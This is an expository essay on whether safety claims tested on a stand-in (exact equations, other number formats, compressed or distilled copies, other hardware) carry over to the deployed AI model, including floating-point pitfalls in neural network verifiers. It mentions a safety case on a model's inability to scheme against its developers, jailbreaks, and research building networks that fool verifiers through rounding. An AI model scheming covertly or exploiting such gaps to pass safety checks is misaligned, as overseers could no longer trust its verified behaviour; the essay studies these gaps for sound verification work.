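# At What Level of Abstraction a Model Must Be Simulated for Safety Claims to Hold

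## What does a safety claim about a model refer to?

Developers and researchers base safety claims about AI models on tests before release, mathematical proofs, and studies of how the models work internally. They might claim that a model refuses harmful requests, or that a small change to a picture does not alter the label the model gives it. Often they study a stand-in for the deployed system, which is the model as users reach it, including its weights, number format, software, hardware, and any surrounding filters and settings. The stand-in may be the network's equations, a compressed copy, a smaller model that imitates the original, or the original running on other machines. Whether a result about a stand-in holds for the deployed system depends on how the two differ and on the kind of result.

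Suppose a laboratory tests a chat model with 16-bit weights on its own servers and finds that it refuses 98% of harmful requests. Phones then run a copy with 4-bit weights. The claim that "the model" refuses 98% of harmful requests is ambiguous, because "the model" could refer to either version.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) documents a similar real case. Gemma 4 is a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The smallest, E2B, takes 4.6 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and 0.8 gigabytes in a format for phones that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights. Google DeepMind reports minimal policy violations across all model sizes in tests with the safety filters off, but does not say which number format the tested copies used. The compressed copies came out about two months after the originals. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4 QAT models*, promises the same "capabilities and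 quality" and does not mention safety. The chip designer Arm offers its own 4-bit copy, *Gemma-4-E2B-IT 8da4w+emb4*, and describes it as "the same model" after compression. Apple also compresses its models and optimizes each one for its target chips.

Arm's phrase is fine in ordinary speech but too loose for a safety claim, because "the model" can mean at least five things, each more concrete than the last.

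### Five levels of description

The theoretical model is the most abstract thing a safety claim can refer to. It is the network as a mathematical function, computed in exact real-number arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn combines these lists with its weights, which are numbers that training has fixed. The lists a layer produces are called activations. From the last activation, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (262,000 of them in Gemma 4). A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

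The simplest way to pick the next token is greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit. This involves no randomness, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same text. Most chatbots instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. In the Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind recommends drawing from at most the 64 most likely tokens.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the theoretical model as *f*(*x*; θ), where the input *x* and the weights θ are made up of real numbers. Nobody has ever run this model, because real numbers can have infinitely many digits and a computer can store only finitely many.

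Where it stops depends on the next level, the weights in a given number format. Floating-point arithmetic works like scientific notation in binary. A number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the layouts of the three formats that matter most here, and the digits and gaps in the table follow from those layouts.

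| Format | Bits for sign, exponent, mantissa | Significant decimal digits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 1, 5, 10 | about 3 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| bf16 | 1, 8, 7 | between 2 and 3 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |

fp16 and bf16 take the same space and spend it differently. bf16 keeps the enormous range of fp32 and gives up digits, so many that it has no way to write 257: above 256 it holds only even whole numbers, up to 512, and then the gaps widen again. fp16 is eight times finer but runs out at 65,504.

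In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16, and its activations exceeded that ceiling. Every logit came out as "not a number", the error value of floating-point arithmetic, although the same model ran normally in bf16 and fp32. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind added a scaling factor to each block of layers to keep activations within fp16's range.

Overflow is easy to notice, but changing the number format can have a subtler effect even when both formats work. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different text from the same model, prompt and hardware by switching between bf16 and fp16. Whether a given token changed depended mainly on the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. When the margin is narrow, rounding errors can reverse the order of those two logits, and the model then generates every later token from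 a different text.

A format still does not settle the result, because the program has to put the operations in some order. In school arithmetic the order of a sum is irrelevant. In fp16 it is not, as a small example from Badash and colleagues shows:

(65504 − 65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 − 65504 = 0

The error in the second line occurs inside the brackets. The exact value there is −65503, but fp16 has only ten mantissa bits, so neighbouring numbers of this size are 2¹⁵ ÷ 2¹⁰ = 32 apart. The result is rounded to the nearest available number, −65504, which loses the 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the placement of brackets can change the result. This also happens with smaller numbers. In bf16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

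A layer of a language model adds up thousands of products for each number it outputs, and programs divide these sums among many processing units to save time. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes one common method, Split-K, which cuts a sum into pieces and combines the partial sums in an order that depends on how the hardware schedules the work. The number of requests a server handles together can also change how the sums are divided. Programs usually keep the running totals in fp32, which reduces the discrepancies these variations cause but doesn't remove them.

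A model's output also depends on the chip that runs the program. Badash and colleagues multiplied two short lists of fp16 numbers, (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), pair by pair and added the products. The exact answer is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.0020 and an Nvidia L40S returned 0. These chips do matrix arithmetic in special units called Tensor Cores, and Nvidia discloses only part of how they order and round a sum. A person could specify the weights, the number format and the program and still not know the last digits of the output.

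The most concrete level is the serving system that users interact with. It includes the operator's instructions before every conversation, the rule for picking tokens, length limits, tools, and input and output filters. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, define the system under test as eight components, including the model and the route through a particular hosting company. They ran the same weights in the same 8-bit format at two hosts, on a benchmark of office tasks, and got scores of 26.12 and 62.25. One host rejected any request with more than four images, although the benchmark called for thirteen, and the other cut answers off at 32,768 tokens despite advertising eight times as many. These were single runs, and they measured office work rather than safety, but the 36-point gap suggests that a score depends on more than the weights.

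Some safety claims are true only of the whole system. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives the example of a server-side check that rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the model writes. The claim "This system never pays out an over-limit refund" then holds even if the operator swaps in a different model, because the check, rather than the model's weights, enforces the limit. In contrast, Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without filters, so the results apply to the bare model and don't cover a system that a developer builds by adding tools and a filter. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that access to web search changes a model's output, as does the choice between the public chat interface and the programmers' interface (the API), and recommends testing both.

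Even careful safety arguments can leave unclear which level of the system they refer to. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind wrote one to show that a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly working against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, tools and guardrails. A model with tools and a memory can do things that the bare network cannot, so an argument about inability needs to define "model" early.

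### Stand-ins that are different networks

The stand-ins discussed so far have the same weights as the original model, apart from rounding to a 16-bit or 8-bit format, and differ from it only in their arithmetic and surroundings. Other stand-ins are designed to differ from the original and would do so even with perfect arithmetic.

A quantized copy has the original's layout, but each weight can take only a few values, at most sixteen for a 4-bit weight. Two such copies may differ. Arm compressed the finished E2B without further training, whereas Google simulated the compression during training so that the weights could adapt to it.

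A distilled student is another model altogether, usually a smaller one, that learns from the outputs of a larger teacher.

The last kind comes from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside networks. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that reconstructs a model's activations from a few active features, which researchers hope people can interpret. Researchers can replace the original activations with the reconstructed ones and run the rest of the model on them, which produces a hybrid that users don't interact with.

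### Four kinds of claim

How much these differences matter depends on the claim, because a change that invalidates one claim can be irrelevant to another.

A universal claim covers every input in some set. The standard example concerns image classifiers: no picture within a small distance ε of a given picture *x*\* gets a different label. Szász and colleagues state it roughly as follows, with *y* for the label of *x*\*:

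for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*\*‖ ≤ ε, and every other label *i*: *f*(*x*; θ)ᵧ ≥ *f*(*x*; θ)ᵢ

The claim is that the score for the right label stays at least as high as every other score throughout the neighbourhood. Because the claim is universal, a single exception refutes it, however rare, so small numerical differences that seem negligible elsewhere can matter here. If the margin is tiny for one picture in the set, adding the same numbers in a different order may be enough to make the claim false. For the deployed network, Szász and colleagues therefore require the inequality to hold for every output that the format, software and hardware could produce.

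The laboratory's 98% is a rate claim, meaning a claim about how often something happens over a collection of prompts. It can remain true when many individual answers change, provided about as many answers turn into refusals as refusals into answers. There is no obvious reason for rounding noise to cause more changes in one direction than the other, but compression might. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 4-bit compression lowered the model Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of medical exam questions by only 1.7%, but lowered its refusal rate on harmful medical requests by 17.8%, so it answered about one in six of the requests it would otherwise have refused. For the phone copy in the opening example, 98% is therefore a guess until somebody runs the test on that copy, and good scores on other tests add little support.

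Rates also depend on factors other than the weights. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same benchmark. A rate reported without its prompts and answer format is therefore incomplete, even as a description of the system that was tested.

A claim about mechanism is about how a model produces an output, for example that a model writing a rhyming couplet chooses the rhyme word first and then builds the line towards it. Matching text cannot establish this, since another network could write the same couplet one word at a time and reach the rhyme without planning it. The evidence has to come from activations and from interventions on them. Rounding seems a lesser worry here. Khatri found that in bf16, changing the number of requests per batch moved activations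 by around 1%, and that simple classifiers reading those activations almost always gave the same result as long as the text was the same. This is evidence about the contents of the activations rather than the mechanism, but it suggests that rounding differences leave those contents mostly intact. A student or a hybrid with rebuilt activations is a more serious problem, because it may produce the same output in a different way.

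Finally, a claim of identity states that a particular output came from a particular model. Badash and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to check that a hosting company runs the model its customers pay for and has not substituted a smaller, cheaper one. If the auditor runs the same prompt through the right model and gets a different output, that does not prove fraud, because an honest company using a different chip may produce slightly different numbers, and sometimes different words. But tolerating small differences makes it easier for a dishonest company to avoid detection. To be sure, the auditor needs to reproduce the computation bit for bit, which requires matching the order of the additions and the behaviour of the chip as well as the weights and the format.

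## When does evidence about a stand-in carry over?

Except for claims of identity, safety claims can carry over even if the stand-in differs somewhat from the deployed system. For claims about decisions and rates, a short calculation gives how much difference is allowed. To test claims about mechanism, researchers need to change something inside the network and observe the effect.

### Single decisions

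Take one decision, such as the next token under greedy decoding or the label a classifier gives a picture. Suppose that on this input no logit in the deployed system differs from the same logit in the stand-in by more than *e*. In the stand-in, option A has the highest logit and leads the runner-up by a margin *m*. At worst, the deployed system's logit for A is lower by *e* and a rival's is higher by *e*, which shrinks the lead by 2*e*:

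lead of A in the deployed system ≥ *m* − 2*e*

So A is certain to stay on top whenever *m* is greater than 2*e*.

With *e* = 0.1, the margin has to exceed 0.2. Suppose the stand-in gives A a logit of 5.00 and B 4.70, a margin of 0.3. In the worst case for A, the deployed system gives A 4.90 and B 4.80, and A still wins. If the stand-in gives B 4.85 instead, the margin is 0.15, and in the worst case B wins with 4.95 against 4.90. A may still win, because the actual errors may be smaller or may push both logits the same way, but the stand-in's result no longer guarantees it.

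The tester only has to measure the margin on the stand-in. Before calculating *e*, the tester can also subtract any error that shifts every logit equally, because it doesn't change the gaps between them.

Finding *e* is harder. In bf16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so storing a logit of that size can move it by 0.0625, on top of any error from earlier layers. Running both systems on ten thousand prompts gives the largest difference only for that sample, and another prompt might produce a larger one. A universal claim, such as one about every picture within ε of a given picture, needs a proven bound on *e* for all those pictures and a margin above 2*e* on each. Pictures near the boundary between two labels will fail the margin condition, because the margin there falls towards zero.

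A greedy answer of 500 tokens involves 500 such decisions. If every margin exceeds 2*e*, the two systems produce the same text. A single margin of 2*e* or less removes the guarantee from that token onward.

### Rates

When the software draws tokens at random, the thing to compare is how likely each system is to give each answer. Let *P* be the deployed system's probability distribution over complete answers to a prompt, and *Q* the stand-in's. An event is any set of answers, for example all the refusals. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to any event:

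TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over events *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

If this distance is 0.03, the refusal rates differ by at most 3 percentage points, and so do the rates of anything else a tester might count. Unfortunately the sum runs over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. Testers can estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence more easily:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

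This is the average, over answers drawn from *P*, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer is under *P* than under *Q*. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, connects the two quantities:

TV(*P*, *Q*) ≤ √(KL(*P*‖*Q*) / 2)

The bound can be loose. If the deployed system refuses with probability 0.98 and the stand-in with probability 0.95, and refusing and complying are the only outcomes, the total variation distance is 0.03. The KL divergence is about 0.012 nats, which gives a bound of 0.078.

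KL divergence is convenient because it adds up over tokens. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences between the two systems' next-token probabilities at each position, averaged over texts that the deployed system writes. The table shows the effect of 0.001 nats per token.

| Tokens | Total KL (nats) | Largest possible difference in any rate | If the stand-in refuses 98%, the deployed system refuses at least |
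|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 91% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

At 1,000 tokens the guarantee is nearly useless, because it limits the difference to one percentage point only if the divergence stays below 0.0000002 nats per token.

Evidence about a stand-in carries over much better for a property that depends only on the first few tokens, because only the divergence at those tokens matters. Refusals often open with an apology or a statement that the model cannot help. If a grader identifies refusals from the first ten tokens, the ten-token row applies even to a 1,000-token answer, provided the divergence at those ten positions is that low. This doesn't help with a model that apologizes and then complies, or with a claim that a long program contains no security flaw.

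Averaging over prompts can also mislead. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is harmful, and the two systems diverge by 0.1 nats per token on those prompts and not at all on the rest. The overall average is still 0.001, but on the harmful prompts the bound reaches 1 after 20 tokens. The compressed medical model kept its exam score but lost much of its refusal rate, which suggests this worry is realistic. Testers should measure the divergence on the prompts the claim is about.

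The bound is also weak for rare failures, because it limits the difference between two probabilities and not their ratio. The one-token bound allows a failure with a one-in-a-million chance in the stand-in to have a 2% chance in the deployed system. A limit on logit errors is more useful for rare failures. If every logit differs by at most *e* between the two systems, and the software samples directly from the resulting probabilities, each token's probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2*e*), or 1.22 for *e* = 0.1. Over ten tokens the factor is at most 7.4, which raises one in a million to at most 7.4 in a million, but over fifty tokens it can reach 22,000.

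Sampling rules can make the KL divergence in these calculations infinite, even if the token responsible hardly ever appears. If both systems draw only from their 64 most likely tokens, a token that ranks 64th in the deployed system and 65th in the stand-in has some probability in the deployed system and none in the stand-in.

For common behaviours, counting how often the deployed system shows the behaviour is usually better than using any of these bounds. If the system refuses 98% of 1,000 independent prompts, that estimate of its refusal rate is accurate to within about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Anyone who can collect the system's logits can probably run this test too. The bounds are more useful when the original test is hard to repeat, for example because it needed weeks of work by human experts.

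### Mechanisms

Neither bound helps with a claim about how a model reaches its answer, since different mechanisms can produce the same text. To tell these mechanisms apart, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) relies on the interventionist account of causation. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would change Y with everything else held fixed. This approach suits neural networks well because researchers can set any activation to any value.

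Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use this idea to define when a simple account of a network is correct. Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z, and the proposed account is that it first computes P = X + Y and then adds Z. An alignment matches each variable in the account to a group of neurons, with a rule for reading the variable's value from their activations. The account is an exact abstraction if intervening on its variables always predicts what the matching intervention does inside the network:

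τ(result of intervention *i* in the network) = result of intervention ω(*i*) in the account

Here τ translates the network's state into values of the account's variables, and ω translates interventions in the same way.

Setting neurons to arbitrary values might put the network in a state that never occurs in use. An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the values from a run on another input. Suppose the base input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input is 5 + 1 + 8. Researchers run both, copy the activations of the neurons aligned with P from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. If the account is right, P is now 6 instead of 5, so the output should be 6 + 4 = 10. If those neurons actually hold Y + Z, the copied value is 9 and the output is 2 + 9 = 11. The intervention can therefore distinguish a network that adds X and Y first from one that adds Y and Z first,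 even though both give the same answer to every ordinary sum.

In a very small case, researchers can check every intervention. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs are both matched or both mismatched. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to combine a base input with one source input and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. They confirmed in code that the account predicts the network's behaviour under all the aligned interventions.

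Trained networks rarely fit an account exactly. Researchers usually measure the fit with approximate abstraction, which requires a score for how similar the network's result is to the account's, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. The simplest version is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the network's output matches the account's prediction. If the output matches for 90 of 100 interventions, the accuracy is 0.9.

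Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only their total remained. Between those layers, the account in which the model adds the first two numbers first was more accurate than the accounts that start with either of the other two pairs, but it was still only partly accurate. A trivial account, in which the intermediate value is already the whole sum, scored perfectly at every layer. This account doesn't specify the order of the additions, so few results could contradict it. A high score therefore means little unless we know how much the account specifies about the computation.

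Whether the evidence carries over also depends on which interventions the researchers tried, which the theory leaves open. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy on inputs and outputs. Using different inputs makes the test stronger, but only for states that those inputs produce. Swaps among sums of numbers from 1 to 10 give no evidence about sums that include 11. An account of how a chat model refuses, tested on ordinary requests, may not hold for the internal states that a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) produces. The usual score is an average, so it supports a claim about how often the account holds across interventions, while a claim that it always holds would need the worst-case result.

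An account of a stand-in also holds for the deployed network if the account is an exact abstraction of the stand-in and the stand-in is an exact abstraction of the deployed network. If either abstraction is only approximate, the errors can add up. For example, if the account fails on 5% of interventions in the stand-in, and the stand-in fails to predict the deployed network on 10% of the matching interventions, the account may fail on up to 15% of them in the deployed network. Measuring that 10% requires intervening on the deployed network itself, because a stand-in such as a transcoder can match a layer's outputs while computing them differently.

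### Proofs and physical machines

Geiger and colleagues suggest assembly code, the low-level instructions for a processor, as an example of an exact abstraction of hardware that operates on bits. Their example treats the hardware as another mathematical model. In the late 1980s, computer scientists argued bitterly over whether a proof can apply to a physical computer as well as to such models.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that a proof about an algorithm cannot carry over to the running program. In his view, people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events, which people can know about only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He was mainly arguing against the computer scientist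 C. A. R. Hoare, who had written in 1969 that the consequences of running a program in any given environment can in principle be deduced from its text.

Ten researchers called this a straw man in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said that nobody in the field promised absolute guarantees, and that proof methods already covered compilers, operating systems and hardware. Yet McCarthy wrote in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) that the field's goal was to "eliminate testing the program on cases", which is close to what Fetzer attacked. But McCarthy also listed ways a verified program could fail, such as a broken machine or a faulty compiler. Fetzer replied to the letter that compilers and chips are physical things too, so the methods that apply to them don't give certainty.

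Some replies are correct only in a narrow sense. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that a one-step proof can show that any program, including one running on real hardware, meets a trivially true specification. That refutes the bare statement that verification is impossible, but the proof is as uninformative as the trivial account of addition. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, removes a confusion by reserving "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the thing that runs, but users still depend on the code.

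The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), gave a better answer. He treated verification as applied mathematics, in which a theorem is about a model and holds for the real thing to the extent that the model fits. Usually nobody can prove the fit, but there can be good evidence for it. He coined the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it represents. He also reported Bevier, Smith and Young's reply that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter.

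Experience since then mostly supports Barwise. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) describes seL4, the core of an operating system, whose functions are all formally verified. Its developers still test its speed, the code that the proof assumes is correct, and whether its interface does what they intended. Paulson also mentions bugs that researchers found in the unverified parts of CompCert, a C compiler. So Fetzer was right that a proof alone cannot guarantee what a machine will do, but for ordinary software the gap between proof and behavior seems narrow.

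An earlier objection is harder to answer, because it applies even if the machine works perfectly. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. The designers had left the moon out of their model of the world, so a proof based on that model would not have revealed the problem.

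Smith argued that a so-called proof of correctness shows only "relative consistency" between a program and a specification. Suppose a specification asks for two numbers whose product is C. Given 14, a program can return 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the specification then excludes 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the simulator also relies on a model. Smith put more trust in long experience with a system in its actual setting.

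The defenders of verification largely accepted this point. McCarthy gave the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. The program's text and the rules of the programming language are enough to prove that it gives the right instructions, but proving that the planes land safely also requires a theory of pilots and aircraft. Barwise thought modelling a system's users and surroundings was much harder than modelling the computer.

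Smith's objection applies to image classifiers. A proof that every picture within distance ε of the original gets the same label relies on ε as a model of harmless change. But shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can move it farther than ε from the original, even though a person would hardly notice. Better arithmetic can't fix this, so developers have to judge separately whether the mathematical condition captures what they care about.

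Fetzer's objection is easier to answer for a conventional program than for a neural network. Barwise argued that nearly true assumptions lead to nearly true conclusions if the world is "continuous enough". Digital circuits meet this condition because engineers build a safety margin into every gate. A gate reads a range of voltages as 1, so a small disturbance leaves the bit unchanged. A network's choice between two labels is not continuous. The margin between their logits depends on the input, and when the logits are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can reverse the choice.

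## Does a proof about the equations hold for the running network?

Most proofs about neural networks concern image classifiers and other small networks, and most treat the network as equations in exact arithmetic. If the network was trained normally and runs in fp32, the proof will nearly always hold for the running network too. It can fail for inputs where it holds by only a tiny margin, for networks that run in lower-precision number formats, and for networks designed to make it fail.

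### What a verifier proves

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a given property for every input in some set. The usual property is the universal claim from earlier, that the network gives every picture within ε of a given picture the same label as that picture. Testing cannot establish this because there are far too many such pictures to try.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never proves anything is sound.

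Interval bound propagation is the simplest sound method. Working one layer at a time, it computes an interval for each number in the network that contains every value the number could take. Suppose a picture has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and ε is 0.1 for each pixel. The network computes two hidden values, sets any negative ones to zero (an operation called ReLU), and combines the results into logits for labels A and B.

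| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| h₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| h₂ = x₁ − x₂ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₂ after ReLU | 0 | 0.3 |
| Logit A = h₁ − h₂ | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Logit B = h₂ | 0 | 0.3 |

In a subtraction, the lowest result comes from the lowest first number and the highest second number, so the lower end for h₂ is 0.5 − 0.6. The last step compares the worst case for A, which is 0.6, with the best case for B, which is 0.3, so A wins for every picture in the set. The calculation takes only two passes through the network, as *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) notes.

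The intervals are often wider than necessary. Logit A reaches 0.6 only if h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.3, but no single picture gives both values. A's true smallest lead over B is 0.5, while the intervals guarantee only 0.3. If the network added a constant 0.4 to logit B, A would still win everywhere by at least 0.1, but the method would fail to prove it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that the bounds can be quite weak for general networks and addressed this by training networks to have tight bounds.

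Complete verifiers split the problem into cases. In the modified example, either h₂ is positive or ReLU sets it to zero. If h₂ is positive, A's lead simplifies to 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.4, which is at least 1.2 − 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.1. If h₂ is set to zero, the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.5. The lead is positive in both cases, so the property holds. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so practical tools use quick bounds to rule out most of them. The best tools can handle networks with more than a million neurons, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025).

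### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier also runs on a computer, so it has to round the ends of its intervals. A careful verifier rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact answer. However, the deployed network does not compute the exact answer.

Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. Let ℓ be the verifier's lower bound on the lead of the right label *y* over another label *i*. In slightly simplified notation, theoretical soundness requires

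ℓ ≤ *f*(*x*; θ)ᵧ − *f*(*x*; θ)ᵢ for every *x* within ε of *x*\*

where *f* is the theoretical model. Practical soundness requires

ℓ ≤ *z*ᵧ − *z*ᵢ for every *x* within ε of *x*\* and every *z* in *D*(*x*)

where *D*(*x*) is the set of all outputs the deployed network could produce for *x*. This set can have more than one member, because the order of operations may vary between runs.

Szász and colleagues prove that the first kind does not imply the second for interval arithmetic and its variants, which are the methods that verifiers use to guarantee theoretical soundness. A sum of three fp32 numbers is enough to see why. Above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, fp32 can represent only even whole numbers. Suppose a network has to add 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1, and the verifier adds them in that order:

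(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Nothing needs rounding, so the verifier's interval is [1, 1], which is exactly right for the theoretical model. Now suppose the deployed network adds the 1 earlier:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0

The exact sum in brackets is 16,777,217, which lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 16,777,216. If a total above 0.5 means label A, the verifier has correctly proved that the equations give A, but the deployed network returns B.

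The verifier could have caught this by doing the operations in the same order as the deployed network. Rounding 2²⁴ + 1 down gives 16,777,216, and rounding it up gives 16,777,218. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves the interval [0, 2], which contains both the deployed answer, 0, and the exact answer, 1. This works in general because a number rounded to the nearest available value always lies between the same number rounded down and rounded up.

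More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped. In 64-bit floating point, the three numbers add up exactly in any order, so even in the deployed order the interval is [1, 1], which excludes the 0 that the deployed network computes. To cover that network, the verifier has to allow for the network's own rounding.

If the order of the additions is unknown, the bound has to hold for every possible order. Counting a + b and b + a as the same, there are three ways to add three numbers in pairs and 34,459,425 ways to add ten. A layer may add thousands of numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that, partly for this reason, practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

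People can also build networks that behave differently in different environments. Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on such networks and misled all of them. Their method also works against verifiers whose arithmetic is sound, because it relies on the difference between the theoretical model and the deployed network.

### Errors in the verifier and proofs about the wrong network

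Some of the false proofs that researchers had found earlier had a simpler cause, which was arithmetic error in the verifier itself. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) studied MIPVerify, which turns verification into an optimization problem for a general-purpose solver. They built small networks for which MIPVerify reported that no input could change the label, although many inputs did, and this happened with all three solvers they tried. Rounding inside the solver had hidden part of the network's behaviour, and a solver with exact arithmetic would have found the right answer. In the 2²⁴ example, by contrast, the verifier makes no arithmetic error, but its proof is about something other than the network in use.

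Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false proofs for networks trained in the ordinary way to resist small changes. They used the verifier MIPVerify on two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each classifier, they adjusted the brightness of 32 test pictures until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter the label. For each picture and each of five implementations of the network, some on a processor and some on a graphics card, they then searched for a nearby picture that the implementation labelled differently. They found one in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them on an implementation that uses the Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors.

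We can't infer from the 82 cases how common false proofs are for ordinary pictures, because Jia and Rinard chose pictures near the limit of what was provable. An incomplete verifier called CROWN proved the property for 29 of the 32 original digits and for none of the adjusted ones, so its looser bounds gave some accidental protection against false proofs. The experiment also mixes the two kinds of error, since MIPVerify's solver does its own rounding.

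Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, isolated the effect of rounding in the network by using a certifier (a fast, incomplete verifier) that computes with exact fractions and whose code has been formally verified. Any false proof must therefore come from rounding in the network, not from errors in the certifier's arithmetic. Murray looked for false proofs on three fp32 image classifiers and found 30 for each, but only with ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far below the usual values of 0.141 to 0.3 for these classifiers. In fp16, false proofs appeared with ε up to about 0.009.

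Murray searched at the usual distances for pairs of real 8-bit pictures that would refute a proof and found none for the three ordinary networks. The search could have missed some, but probably not many, because rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most pictures pass the check by a wide margin.

The results were different when Murray altered the same networks to enlarge the rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was still right on 98.33% of test pictures, compared with 98.40% for the original. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 pictures, and the search refuted 24 of those approvals. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, the search refuted 370 approvals, or 7.9%. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones because they are almost the same in exact arithmetic. An exact-arithmetic proof is therefore decent evidence about the running network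 when a developer checks their own fp32 network, but much weaker evidence when a regulator checks a network supplied by somebody else.

Verification researchers know about the problem and have partly worked around it. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the field's annual contest, which thirteen tools entered. Tools earned 10 points for a right answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so the organizers needed a way to decide which answers were right. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct.

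In 2026 the organizers ran each counterexample through one fixed version of the software that executes the network. The input had to meet its conditions exactly. If the output missed its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the result did not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle them for every implementation. According to Murray, many tools, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

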